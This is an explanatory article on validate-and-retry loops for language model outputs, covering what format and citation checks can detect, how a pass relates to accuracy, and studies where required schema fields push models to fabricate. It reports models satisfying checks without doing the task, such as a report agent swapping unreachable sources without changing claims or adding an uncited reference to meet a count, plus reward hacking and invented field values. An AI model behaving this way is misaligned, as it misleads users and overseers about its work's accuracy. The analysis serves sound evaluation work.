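# Retrying language model outputs until rule-based checks pass, and what that selects for

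## How a validate-and-retry loop works and what its rules can see

Language models return text, but most software that calls one needs something stricter, such as a record with named fields, a number in a numeric field, or a citation to a source that exists. Models usually provide this when asked, but not always. Developers therefore put a validator between the model and the rest of the system, a small program that accepts or rejects each output by fixed rules. In a validate-and-retry loop, the system calls the model again each time the validator rejects an output, until one passes or the retries run out.

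OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (August 2024) lists "retrying requests repeatedly" among the workarounds developers had long used to get output in the right format. This was mostly JSON, a plain-text notation programs use to exchange data. Systems that write research papers and reports now use the same kind of loop on whole drafts. They run automatic checks, including checks on citations and experimental results, and send the draft back to the model when a check fails.

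### One invoice through the loop

In outline the program is short:

```
prompt = task
repeat up to retry_budget times:
    output = model(prompt)
    errors = validator(output)
    if there are no errors:
        return output as a success
    prompt = task + output + errors   # leave this line out for a blind retry
return failure
```

Suppose a program reads invoices and must return an invoice number and a total. One invoice gives the total as 1,480. The validator has four rules: the output parses as JSON, both fields are present, the invoice number matches the supplier's pattern, and the total is a positive number.

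On the first attempt the model returns `{"invoice": "A-113", "total": 1,480}`. JSON does not allow a comma inside a number, so the output fails to parse and the validator rejects it. On the next attempt the model returns `{"invoice": "A-113", "total": 1840}`. This parses, both fields are present, the pattern matches, and the total is positive, so the loop reports success. But the model has swapped two digits, and the total is now 360 too high. The rejected output had the right figure, but the program never compared either number with the page, so it could not detect the error. A wrong output that the validator accepts is called a false pass.

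The invoice is invented, but real extraction systems make the same sort of mistake. *OCR or Not?* (2026), which tests models on real business documents, describes a model that gave a line item's quantity as 7 instead of 13. The software that turned the page into text had put the item number and the quantity side by side, which probably caused the error. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), a model listed someone's occupation as "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". A rule that only requires a list of strings accepts either occupation.

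### What each rule has to read

A rule can check only the data the program passes to it, so the quickest way to judge a rule is to look at its input. The table applies each kind of rule to the wrong total of 1,840.

| What the rule reads | Typical rules | Effect on the total of 1,840 |
|---|---|---|
| The output, one field at a time | JSON syntax, types, patterns, lengths | Passes |
| The output, several fields together | Total equals net amount plus tax | Fails, if the other two figures are right |
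| An outside index | The invoice number exists in the purchase ledger; a paper's identifier resolves | Passes, unless the rule also compares the amount |
| A source text | The extracted figure appears on the page | Fails, unless 1,840 appears elsewhere on the page |
| The result of running code | The accounting software imports the record; a document compiles | Passes |

Rules about syntax, types, length or the presence of a citation are structural checks: they concern form. A factual check compares what the output says with evidence about the world or with a source text. Engineers often describe validators as "deterministic", and it is easy to hear more in that word than it means. A deterministic rule is repeatable: the same output gets the same verdict every time. A rule that rejects every total above 1,000 is perfectly deterministic and would throw out the correct invoice along with the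 wrong one. (Rules that query an index are repeatable only as far as the index stays the same and the server answers.)

Some deterministic rules do test facts, and the easiest way to write one is to check that fields agree. Suppose the record must also include the net amount, 1,184, and the tax, 296. A rule that the total must equal their sum, 1,480, rejects a total of 1,840, even though the check doesn't use the invoice itself. This works because whoever issued the invoice made the figures add up, and misreading one of them usually makes the sum wrong. The rule can't detect an error when the model copies three consistent figures from the wrong invoice.

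*Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to the budget volumes of the Indian state of Karnataka, for which no answer key existed. Its checks compare the sums of detailed spending lines with the totals printed above them, and totals in one table with the same totals in another. The paper reports accuracy of 73% to 96% across the volumes, based on these checks. Those percentages measure agreement within the document, so they are indirect evidence of accuracy, though rather good evidence when the tables are long.

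Arithmetic rules can also catch errors that a model reviewer misses. In *Deep Academic Survey*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had two model instances audit a sample of machine-written summaries of scientific papers, then ran a deterministic arithmetic check over the quantitative comparisons. The check found an error that both models had missed. Very likely, the error was describing a fall from about 10,000 seconds to 24 as four orders of magnitude, when the real factor is about 417.

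### Three ways of enforcing a rule

A blind retry sends the original prompt again without explaining why the last output failed, and relies on chance variation to produce something better. A feedback retry shows the model its failed output and the validator's error message. Constrained decoding removes the need to retry for format because, as the model generates, software blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the format.

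*Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's current guide to its version of this feature, promises that the model will not omit a required key or choose a value outside a permitted list, and says developers don't need to validate or retry badly formatted responses. It names two exceptions: safety refusals and responses cut off by the length limit. When the feature came out, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-4o model scored 100% with it on a test of complex formats, while an older GPT-4 model without it scored less than 40%. On the invoice, constrained decoding would have ruled out the comma but allowed either 1840 or 1480, since both are numbers.

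### Validity and accuracy

Validity is the share of outputs that pass the validator. Accuracy is the share whose content is right, judged independently of the validator. A validate-and-retry loop already computes validity, so a dashboard can show it without extra work, but measuring accuracy requires somebody to work out the right answers.

Singh and colleagues measured both schema compliance and the accuracy of values for 21 models. Each model received a text, a question and a schema, which is a formal description of the fields and types the JSON must contain, and the researchers compared every value in the answer with a reference. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time and got 79.8% of the values right, but it reproduced the entire reference record in only 46.9% of cases. If any difference from the reference counts as wrong, its wrong-but-valid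 rate, the share of all outputs that pass the schema and are wrong, was roughly half.

The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as an error where the reference has "American", and so do correct items in the wrong order. A softer score that gives credit for overlapping words puts GPT-5.4 at 86.9%. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, so the gap may well be smaller today. These factors less easily explain the loose relation between passing the schema and getting values right. GLM-4.7 passed the schema 96.5% of the time, less often than GPT-5.4, but got slightly more values right (80.4%). Schematron-8B, a small model built for extraction, passed 98.7% of the time with 73.1% of values right. Accuracy also varied greatly with the source material. The best model on each kind of source got 83.0% of values right on ordinary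 text, 67.2% on text transcribed from page images and 23.7% on long meeting transcripts.

Other benchmarks make the same distinction. *LLMStructBench* (2026) reports document validity separately from extraction accuracy. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset of extractions from web pages, a newer model, GPT-5.6, complied with the schema in 98.8% of 2,761 calls using OpenAI's structured mode; Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 98.3% in Anthropic's. The paper describes outputs with correct structure but imprecise values as an open problem, although its score for values measures similarity of wording and so cannot give the share of correct answers. The probability that an output is right once it has passed is a separate quantity, which depends on both the model and the rule.

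### What the gates in five systems check

Spring AI, a Java framework for connecting applications to language models, documents a simple version of this loop. Its *Schema Validation & Self-Correction* describes an option to retry with feedback. The framework derives a schema from the data type the programmer wants and checks the response against it. If the check fails, the framework adds the error, such as a missing required field, to the prompt and calls the model again, up to three attempts by default. Programmers can combine this option with a provider's constrained decoding, which helps with models that sometimes output their reasoning instead of JSON. The rules apply only to the output. In the documentation's running example, a request for a random actor's filmography, a film the actor never made would pass as long as its title is a string in the right place.

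Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) built PaperClaw, described in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, to take a project from a field of study to a finished paper. An agent compiles the manuscript, reads the error log and fixes the source until the document builds. A deterministic reviewer then checks for forbidden packages, excess pages, text running into the margins, undefined citations, missing figures and missing parts such as the abstract. The system repeats this cycle until the reviewer finds no problems. A separate validator looks up each reference by identifier in one scholarly index and by title in another, and labels it verified, mismatch, not found or unknown. The writing model receives only validated entries.

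These rules establish that a cited work exists and that the bibliography describes it properly. They do not test citation support, meaning whether the source backs up the claim it is cited for. The reviewer's listed checks do not cover the experiments either. PaperClaw has a demonstration mode in which the model describes plausible results without running anything, and a paper written that way could compile as cleanly as any other. Ye and colleagues say their safeguards reduce known failures but do not guarantee correct science.

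*Spark-to-Paper* (Qian, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper-writing system that runs inside a coding assistant and has gates that come closer to checking facts. If no experiment has run, its manuscript gate rejects any result in the draft; if data exist, it flags quantitative statements that the supplied evidence does not support. If that evidence is missing, the gate fails the draft instead of relying on a model's judgment. Other gates check the plan, figures, compilation and bibliography. In the bibliography check, an invalid identifier stops the process but a network error only produces a warning, so a draft can go forward with an unchecked reference when an index is unreachable.

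Qian and colleagues tested the gates with a model from the Claude family by planting 36 unsupported claims in the source material. Single-pass drafting without gates caught 5 of them, while the gated system caught 25 and missed 11. This is decent evidence that a gate can improve content when it can compare that content with evidence, but the gated system also included some model-based checks, and the experiment does not measure their contribution separately. The gates do not check whether an experiment was well designed or an argument holds, and a model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim.

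Deep Academic Survey, which writes literature surveys, checks and retries each paragraph separately. A rule checker tests citation syntax, whether each cited identifier belongs to the set of candidate papers, whether the planned citations are present, and many formatting points. The drafting model gets up to six attempts at each paragraph, after which the system may keep the latest version if only minor problems remain. A model then reviews the section for relevance and citation coverage, but it does not read the cited papers, so Xu and colleagues do not claim that it verifies whether those papers support the text.

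In their ablation with the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, all 30 surveys compiled with the checker and 27 compiled without it. The score for the flow of the argument fell from 4.28 to 3.98 out of 5 without the checker, while the score for citation support, given by model judges, was 4.00 either way. The paper summaries that feed the system show a similar split. In a sample of 200, every record was valid JSON with every field present and correctly typed. A closer audit of 20 records found 93 of 100 judgments correct, but only 16 of 20 for the part that reports experimental results.

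*MIRA* (Wu, Tuo and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit about what a pass means. It describes an agent that searches the web and writes illustrated reports. A gate checks each report's length, the number of images and sources, whether the agent opened each cited page, whether those pages are reachable, and whether every image has a caption. A detailed report needs at least ten images and eight sources. After a first rejection, the agent may revise and resubmit twice. The gate does not judge whether a claim is true, relevant or supported by the page it cites, and the paper calls acceptance a "deliverability status rather than a factual correctness score".

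On 32 requests with the small open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the gate raised the number of compliant reports from none to 25 and the score on a benchmark of research reports from 43.19 to 47.73. It used about 20 extra model calls per request. But Wu and colleagues also reopened the source pages for some accepted reports, and their notes show how a model can satisfy a rule without doing what the rule was for. The gate had rejected the first draft of a short report on Roman concrete because three references were unreachable. The model replaced them with three other pages without changing a sentence of the report or renumbering its citations. One claim then pointed to the wrong page, and another cited a page that did not contain it. A longer report on the same subject described a picture of a highway overpass, with a micrograph set into it, as a diagram of hot mixing. The gate had twice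 rejected that report for having seven sources when the rule required eight. The draft passed after the model added an eighth reference, which no sentence cites.

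## Estimating what a pass says about accuracy

A pass is evidence that an output is right only if right outputs pass more often than wrong ones. Three numbers determine how strong that evidence is. Let *p* be the probability that the model's output is right before any check, *a* the share of right outputs that the validator passes, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that it passes. Out of 1,000 outputs, the validator passes 1,000 × *p* × *a* right ones and 1,000 × (1 − *p*) × *b* wrong ones. Dividing the right passes by all the passes gives the accuracy of what the loop accepts:

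```
P(right given pass) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)
```

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states Bayes' rule in terms of odds, the chance that an output is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. A pass multiplies those odds by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of right outputs that pass and *b* is the share of wrong outputs that pass. For a given model and task, only that ratio can change accuracy. A validator that passes 99% of both right and wrong outputs leaves accuracy unchanged, as does one that passes 10% of both, though the stricter one causes far more retries.

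The table works through four validators for a model that is right 70% of the time.

| Validator | *a* | *b* | *a*/*b* | Accuracy after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format check unrelated to content | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 70.0% |
| Format check loosely related to content | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 78.7% |
| Comparison with good evidence | 0.99 | 0.05 | 19.8 | 97.9% |
| Rule that rejects honest but awkward answers | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 60.9% |

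The unrelated format check rejects one output in ten, so its logs show many rejections, but it doesn't change accuracy. The rule against awkward answers lowers accuracy. Suppose the total on an invoice is smudged. The correct output is "illegible", but a rule requiring a positive number rejects that and accepts an invented figure. A team with such a rule would get more accurate outputs by switching it off, even though its pass rate after a few retries would approach 100%.

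The share of accepted conclusions that are correct depends on *p* as well as on the ratio. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives an example in which a checker accepts 90% of correct conclusions and 1% of wrong ones, a ratio of 90. If one proposed conclusion in a hundred is correct, only 47.6% of the accepted ones are correct.

### Blind retries on one input

If blind retries are independent draws, every attempt has the same *p*, *a* and *b*. An attempt passes with probability *s* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, and it is both right and passes with probability *pa*. For the loop to stop at the third attempt, the first two must fail, which has probability (1 − *s*)² whether the third output is right or wrong. That factor cancels when we divide the probability of being right and passing by the probability of passing, so a passing output is right with probability *pa*/*s*, however many attempts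 it took.

Retries do change how often the loop returns anything. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of ending with a right output after up to *N* attempts:

```
P(loop returns a right output) = (p·a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

With the loosely related format check, a single attempt returns a right output for 66.5% of inputs, a wrong one for 18.0%, and nothing for the rest. Three attempts return a right output for 78.4% and a wrong one for 21.2%. Right and wrong answers grow in the same proportion, so retrying makes the system answer more often without making its answers more accurate. Someone who counts only the extra right answers will mistake this for a gain in accuracy.

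*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) states that with unlimited resampling, accuracy converges to the share of accepted outputs that are correct. This applies to one input at a time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) that across inputs of mixed difficulty, passes that took many attempts are more often wrong. The argument also requires some randomness in the sampling, because a system that always returns the model's most probable output will mostly repeat the output it has just rejected.

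### How feedback breaks the assumption

In a feedback retry, the new output depends on the previous one and on the rule it broke, so the model can change only the part the validator checks. In that case, *p*, *a* and *b* from the first attempt no longer apply to the second.

Of 1,000 first attempts, the loosely related format check passes 845 and rejects 155, of which 35 are right and 120 wrong. If feedback repairs the form of all 155 without changing their content, everything passes, and accuracy among accepted outputs falls back to 70%, where blind retries would have kept it at 78.7%. Accuracy falls because badly formed outputs were more likely to be wrong, and the repair lets them pass with their errors intact.

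The same repair can help when a rule mostly rejects right answers. With pass rates of 0.60 for right outputs and 0.90 for wrong ones, the validator rejects 280 right outputs and 30 wrong ones. If the right ones were rejected only for something like date notation, fixing the notation raises accuracy from 60.9% to 70%. This doesn't work for the smudged invoice, because the rule accepts no form of "illegible" and the model can pass only by changing its answer. Feedback may also lead the model to reread the source, which can raise *p*. The formula cannot predict which of these will happen, so with a feedback loop, accuracy has to be measured separately on the outputs the loop finally accepts.

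### Why ten format rules may add little to one

Aksu also proves that passing several checks multiplies the odds that an output is right by the product of the checks' ratios, provided that their errors are independent among right outputs and among wrong ones. Ten such checks, each passing 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, would multiply the odds by about 99 and raise accuracy from 70% to 99.6%.

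Format rules rarely come close to this. An output that hits the length limit may lack its closing bracket, its last two required fields and its list of sources, and so break four rules for one reason. If all ten rules always fail on the same outputs, they amount to a single rule and accuracy stays at 78.7%. Real sets of rules fall somewhere in between. Aksu shows that checks using the same evidence cannot together beat the best decision anyone could make from that evidence. Ten rules that check only an output's form therefore can't provide more information about its content than the form does.

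Extra rules can also cause more retries without helping to separate right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose each of ten rules independently rejects 2% of right outputs and 2% of wrong ones. Together they pass 82% of each, so the loop retries nearly one output in five with no gain in accuracy.

Iyengar measured correlated errors in model judges, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the competition problems in MATH-500. One judge, picked at random from eight, accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%, so the ratio of the two rates fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right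 answers by 7%. These judges voted on content, whereas an output must usually satisfy every format rule, so the two cases are only roughly comparable. Still, the results show that the number of checks isn't enough to tell how much they add.

Evidence about citations is more directly relevant. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-audited the citations in 50 survey papers about AI and judged 13 references to be fabricated. Eleven of these were in two papers. One of those papers also had the most metadata errors, and the other had the most references that only partly matched a real work. Separate rules for invented works, wrong metadata and partial matches would have flagged many of the same papers.

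### What else a rule selects for

The formula applies to any property of an output, not only correctness. Suppose each citation in a draft resolves with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the rule requires all of them to resolve. A draft with two citations passes 64% of the time (0.8²), and a draft with eight passes 17% of the time (0.8⁸). If the model writes the two kinds equally often, about 79% of accepted drafts have two citations, even though no rule favors drafts with fewer citations. The same happens with optional fields, quotations and figures, since each extra checked item is another chance to fail.

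The preference for short reference lists is weaker if bad citations cluster in a few drafts. If a fifth of drafts had only bad citations and the rest had none, drafts with short and long lists would both pass 80% of the time, and the preference would disappear. The two worst papers in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* suggest clustering, but a much larger audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found that the recent rise in non-existent references came mostly from papers with a few of them among many real ones. If machine-written drafts follow that pattern, those with long reference lists are at a real disadvantage.

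Reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding some of its outputs) makes this kind of selection visible, because the model learns to produce whatever earns the reward. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos. In its experiments, when the reward for correct format was large, the model learned to skip intermediate actions and output an answer, even a random guess, because only the actions could break the format. A model in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned to avoid errors by giving very short or uninformative answers.

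Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found similar effects when they rebuilt five training methods meant to improve factual accuracy. The methods ended up rewarding format, length or brevity. One method, designed for short questions with a known answer, produced one-word replies to prompts that asked for long ones. Another rewarded any claim that evidence supported, relevant or not, and 36% of its biographies contained irrelevant claims.

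Blind retries have a weaker effect because they leave the model unchanged and only select among outputs it already produces. They can still change the mix of accepted outputs substantially, as the citation example shows, and the shift will compound if someone later trains a model on those outputs.

### Whether careless form goes with careless content

The best argument for structural checks is that errors in form and content may have the same cause. A model that loses its place in a long document may skip a required field and misread a figure in the same output. Someone who pastes in an invented reference may not have checked the results either. If so, *b* is lower than *a* even for a rule that doesn't check facts.

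Zhao and colleagues have suggestive evidence of this from 30,981 manuscripts rejected by moderators at the preprint server arXiv. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in those manuscripts did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they presumably rejected most of these papers for other reasons. Zhao and colleagues say only that the pattern is "consistent with" invented citations accompanying other quality problems. That caution seems right, because rejection is a rough measure of quality and some moderators may have noticed the invented references.

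In an older parallel from human work, *Willingness to Share Research Data* (Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar, 2011) examined 49 psychology papers and found that reluctance to share data was associated with weaker statistical evidence and more reporting errors.

Even an output's length can indicate whether it is correct. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that correct outputs were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload it tested, so a length limit might have raised accuracy there without any check of the content. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), a model trained on mathematics problems with a reward for format alone improved as fast as one rewarded for correct answers, but only for about 15 training steps. After that it barely improved, because it had learned the form of a solution and the reward didn't help it learn the content.

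Other evidence suggests that form and content can be unrelated. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (2026), a common failure was putting the answer under the wrong key, such as "result" instead of "answers". A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model broke the format in 65% of its outputs for individual papers and a 122-billion-parameter version in 42%, while Gemma 4's outputs always followed it. These differences did not match differences in extraction quality. *Planning, Creation, Usage* (2024) had found, however, that earlier models that produced correct JSON more often also used tools better. Both papers compare different models, but a retry loop chooses between outputs of the same model. A strong model can be good at both form and content even if its malformed outputs are as accurate as its well-formed ones.

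*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) provides enough data to calculate *a* and *b*. Ray tested three models with fewer than 3 billion parameters on five kinds of task, requested JSON in the prompt without enforcing it, and graded the answers even when the JSON was broken. The rates below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Accuracy before the check | *a* | *b* | Accuracy among valid outputs |
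|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | 19.7% | 61% | 62% | 19.5% |
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% | 10% | 44% | 10% |
| Object tracking | 29.0% | 100% | 98% | 29% |
| Boolean logic | 36.8% | 74% | 10% | 82% |

Across all tasks, outputs in valid JSON were about as likely to be correct as outputs in general, but the results varied widely by task. In boolean logic, a valid output was more than twice as likely to be correct as one picked at random. In arithmetic, nine in ten correct answers were in invalid JSON, so keeping only valid outputs would have cut accuracy by two thirds. Perhaps models that wrote out their working got the sum right but broke the JSON format, since Ray notes that small models may need to write down intermediate steps. The models are tiny, and the figures pool all three, so the boolean result may partly reflect one model being better at both JSON formatting and logic.

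Strong models rarely break schema rules. On the text portion of the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema in 99.97% of cases. When so few outputs are rejected, *a* and *b* are both close to 1, and the outputs that pass are about as accurate as outputs overall. A shared cause can matter only for rules that the model still breaks fairly often, which may include rules on citations.

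### Measuring *a* and *b* on labelled outputs

A team can estimate how well passing its own rule indicates accuracy by labelling a sample of first attempts, including those the validator rejected. Many loops discard rejected outputs, but a team needs them to calculate either rate. The labeller should not see the validator's results and should judge content apart from form. For the invoice in the previous section, the output with a comma inside 1,480 counts as right, because that was the total on the page. Singh and colleagues' scoring gives no credit to output that fails the schema. That suits a benchmark, but it cannot measure how many right answers a schema rule rejects.

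Suppose the sample has 200 outputs, 140 right and 60 wrong, and the validator passes 133 of the right ones and 36 of the wrong ones. Then *a* is 0.95, *b* is 0.60 and the ratio is 1.58, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.28 to 1.95. At *p* = 0.70, that interval gives an accuracy of 75% to 82% after a pass. The whole interval is above 1, so passing is some evidence that an output is right. An interval centred on 1 would mean that the rule has no clear effect on accuracy, though the team might keep it because the next program needs valid input. If the whole interval were below 1, the team should rewrite the rule. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 60 wrong outputs, so a model that is right 95% of the time needs a much larger sample to produce as many.

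Anyone planning to retry should label several outputs for each input. Hard inputs can cause errors in both form and content, so a rule may predict accuracy across the whole batch but not help choose between two attempts at the same input. This may partly explain the link between length and accuracy in *Give Up to Get More*, since the inputs that models failed more often also produced longer outputs. Iyengar found a modest version of the problem in a model that scored software patches. The model ranked a right patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when the two came from anywhere in the dataset, but only 75% of the time when both addressed the same issue.

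Averaging over inputs can also make a forecast inaccurate. On GPQA, with 64 samples per question, a forecast based on average acceptance rates was that using nine judge calls instead of one would add 10.0 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly. The actual gain was 4.8 points. When Iyengar used each question's own rates, estimated from a pilot with 32 labelled samples per question, the forecast was 4.6 points.

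To find out what an extra rule adds, the team can calculate its *a* and *b* only on outputs that pass the existing rules. A rule that looks useful on its own may have a ratio of 1 on those outputs, because the existing rules already reject the outputs it would reject.

The estimates also stop being valid when the model changes. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using a longer test suite to decide which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. The better model's mistakes were harder for the same tests to catch. GPT-4o also wrote fewer wrong programs, so the programs that passed could still be correct more often than Vicuna-7B's. But a team that upgraded its model and kept the old value of *b* would overestimate how well its tests catch wrong programs.

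## Writing field rules that allow an honest missing answer

Documents often lack information that a schema requires. Examples include the smudged invoice total in the previous section and a support ticket for a phone call that nobody transcribed. The honest output is some form of "not stated in the document", but many ordinary field rules reject it.

### How a missing answer becomes an error

Documentation from Nous Research for Instructor, a Python library that runs validate-and-retry loops, gives an example in which the input is "John, age unknown" and the output record must include an age. If the model leaves the age out, the library returns the error "field required" and calls the model again, up to three times, to get "better extraction". The input says the age is unknown, so retrying can't extract it. The model can invent a number, which passes, or keep leaving the field out until the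 retries end.

In a JSON schema, "required" means that a key must be present, but does not restrict its value. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) tested a schema for decision records on 164 deliberately damaged copies. The schema rejected every copy that lacked a required property and accepted every copy with an emptied field. A required text field can therefore still hold "not stated". That honest answer becomes impossible when the field also has a restrictive rule, such as a number type, a date pattern, a minimum number of list items, or an enum (a closed list of permitted values). In an extreme case, a clinical schema in *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) accepts only "true" for its safety flags.

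Providers warn about this, though not prominently. Google Cloud's *Structured output* says that marking a field as required forces the model to provide a value, and that without enough context the model answers mainly from its training data. OpenAI's structured mode makes every field required, and its guide notes that the model can hallucinate to fit the schema when the input is unrelated to it.

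The loop's logs may not reveal a problem, because models tend to fill the field on the first attempt. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, ran a feedback loop with nine models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, and classified none of the 1,126 failed attempts as a missing field. The questions came from benchmarks with known answers, so the models had little reason to leave anything out. *CASCADE* (2026), which describes a system for predicting the effects of disturbing gene networks, reports a more relevant test. Its developers added a check for an unset field and tried it on three ambiguous queries with two models. Both models chose a value every time, so the check never fired. Six calls are weak evidence of how often models guess, but a check for missing values can't detect a guess when it happens.

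### The PhantomFill experiment

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the format matters. The main inputs were 40 social media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but no reply text. Thirteen models had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific claim about the replies had to be invented, so a program could score the JSON outputs without judging whether they were plausible.

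Each model answered the same question about the same posts in three formats. The first was two to four sentences of prose. The second was JSON in which the model could decline to fill any field by entering an escape value, which was "insufficient_evidence" for closed lists and null elsewhere. The third was JSON with no escape values, and it required a sentiment from a closed list, a list of themes with a minimum length, and a representative quote. The table gives the share of trials in which the model fabricated an answer, out of 40 trials in most cases.

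| Model | Prose | JSON with escape values | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Six other open-weight models | 92–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

Ten of the thirteen models reached a 100% fabrication rate when fields were required. Haiku avoided fabricating in all 40 trials by refusing the format and explaining in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet, the third exception, usually filled in the form.

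Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. This is hard to dispute for GPT-5.5, which almost always pointed out the missing replies when it could write prose but had no permitted way to report them in a closed field. The evidence is weaker for most of the other models. Six of the nine open-weight models fabricated in at least 92% of their prose answers, so the format could hardly make them worse, and Sonnet did slightly better in JSON than in prose. These models need a different remedy than GPT-5.5 does.

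The controls make general caution an unlikely explanation for the refusals. Usman also wrote two versions of each of 20 support tickets, one with a transcript of the customer's call and one with only a note that nobody had transcribed it. With the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every required field correctly on all 20 tickets.

### Which fields held inventions

On the tickets without transcripts, GPT-5.5 again fabricated information in 0% of trials in prose, 0% with escape values and 100% with required fields. With required fields, it invented a customer sentiment, chosen from a closed list, in all 20 outputs. This was usually "frustrated", which the model inferred from the ticket's high priority and three earlier contacts. It invented complaints in 3 of the 20 outputs. It never invented a quote, because the quote field accepted any text and the model wrote something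 like "no quote available" there.

The Claude models fabricated nothing on these tickets in any format. Under required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time, while Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Yet Sonnet had invented the mood of a crowd in 90% of trials. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing one person's words more than summarizing a crowd, or that asking for a verbatim quote makes the missing information more obvious. Either way, a team can't assume that a model that behaves well on one kind of document will do so on another.

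Escape values helped the models that were already least likely to fabricate. GPT-5.5 used them in every trial and Opus in 91%, but eight of the nine open-weight models still fabricated in at least 92% of trials. Usman writes that all nine ignored the escape, but this overstates the result for Gemma 4 26B, whose fabrication rate fell from 88% in prose to 60% with the escape value.

Usman then repeated the test on five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which can itself reduce accuracy. The models could not refuse in prose, but they could always choose the escape value. All five fabricated in every trial. In about 200 outputs, none used the escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the quote, though 12 used it for a less important field, the level of controversy. Usman takes this as a sign that the models could produce the escape value but would not use it in place of a substantive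 answer. Twelve outputs may be too few to support that conclusion. The same five models had fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so they may not have detected that the replies were missing.

Telling models not to infer sentiment did not remove the need for a better schema. The instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4% in an earlier version of the prose task. When the fields were required, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5, over ten trials per model. Opus still avoided fabricating, and Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it set every field to null.

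The study is limited by its use of artificial English inputs from only two domains and its reliance on a model to judge the prose answers. Usman also accessed the GPT and Claude models through command-line tools that may add hidden instructions. Newer models may do better.

### What a loop would do with the refusals

PhantomFill prompted each model once, without a retry loop, so the effect of a loop has to be inferred. The inference is fairly safe because a validator with these rules rejects exactly the outputs that Usman counted as honest. Haiku's prose is not JSON, Opus's own format lacks the required keys, and Phi-4's nulls are not on the closed list. In the notation of the previous section, *a* is zero on such inputs and *b* is close to one. The loop therefore accepts only invented answers, and more retries make it more likely to accept one.

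Opus fabricated in about 7 of 53 trials. If each retry had that probability independently, a loop with three attempts would return a fabrication for roughly 35% of the posts. Haiku's 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate as high as 9%, which would give up to 25% after three attempts. These figures assume retries without feedback and the same risk on every post. Feedback could raise the rate, since the error message includes the requirement that the field have a value. If the model keeps refusing, the loop reports a failure and logs an honest answer alongside truncated JSON.

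No published experiment seems to have run such a loop on unanswerable inputs. In the closest study, *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, De and Pavuluri (2026) asked seven models to rate a speaker's pain from transcripts of neutral sentences like "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." The output format allowed null and had a flag for abstaining. With ordinary prompts, six models abstained at least 99% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 91% of the time. They then told the models that a physician needed a rating immediately and that abstaining "is not an option in this workflow". Abstention fell to 57% for GPT-5.2, 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15% for Llama, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed above 95%.

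GPT-5.2 abstained between 18% and 100% of the time across three versions of the same message, so the wording of a validation error could matter just as much. When GPT-5.2 did give a rating, it reported an average confidence of only 0.27. A schema with no confidence field would keep the rating and discard the low confidence. The parallel with retry loops isn't exact, because the pressure came in the first prompt and was stronger than a typical error message.

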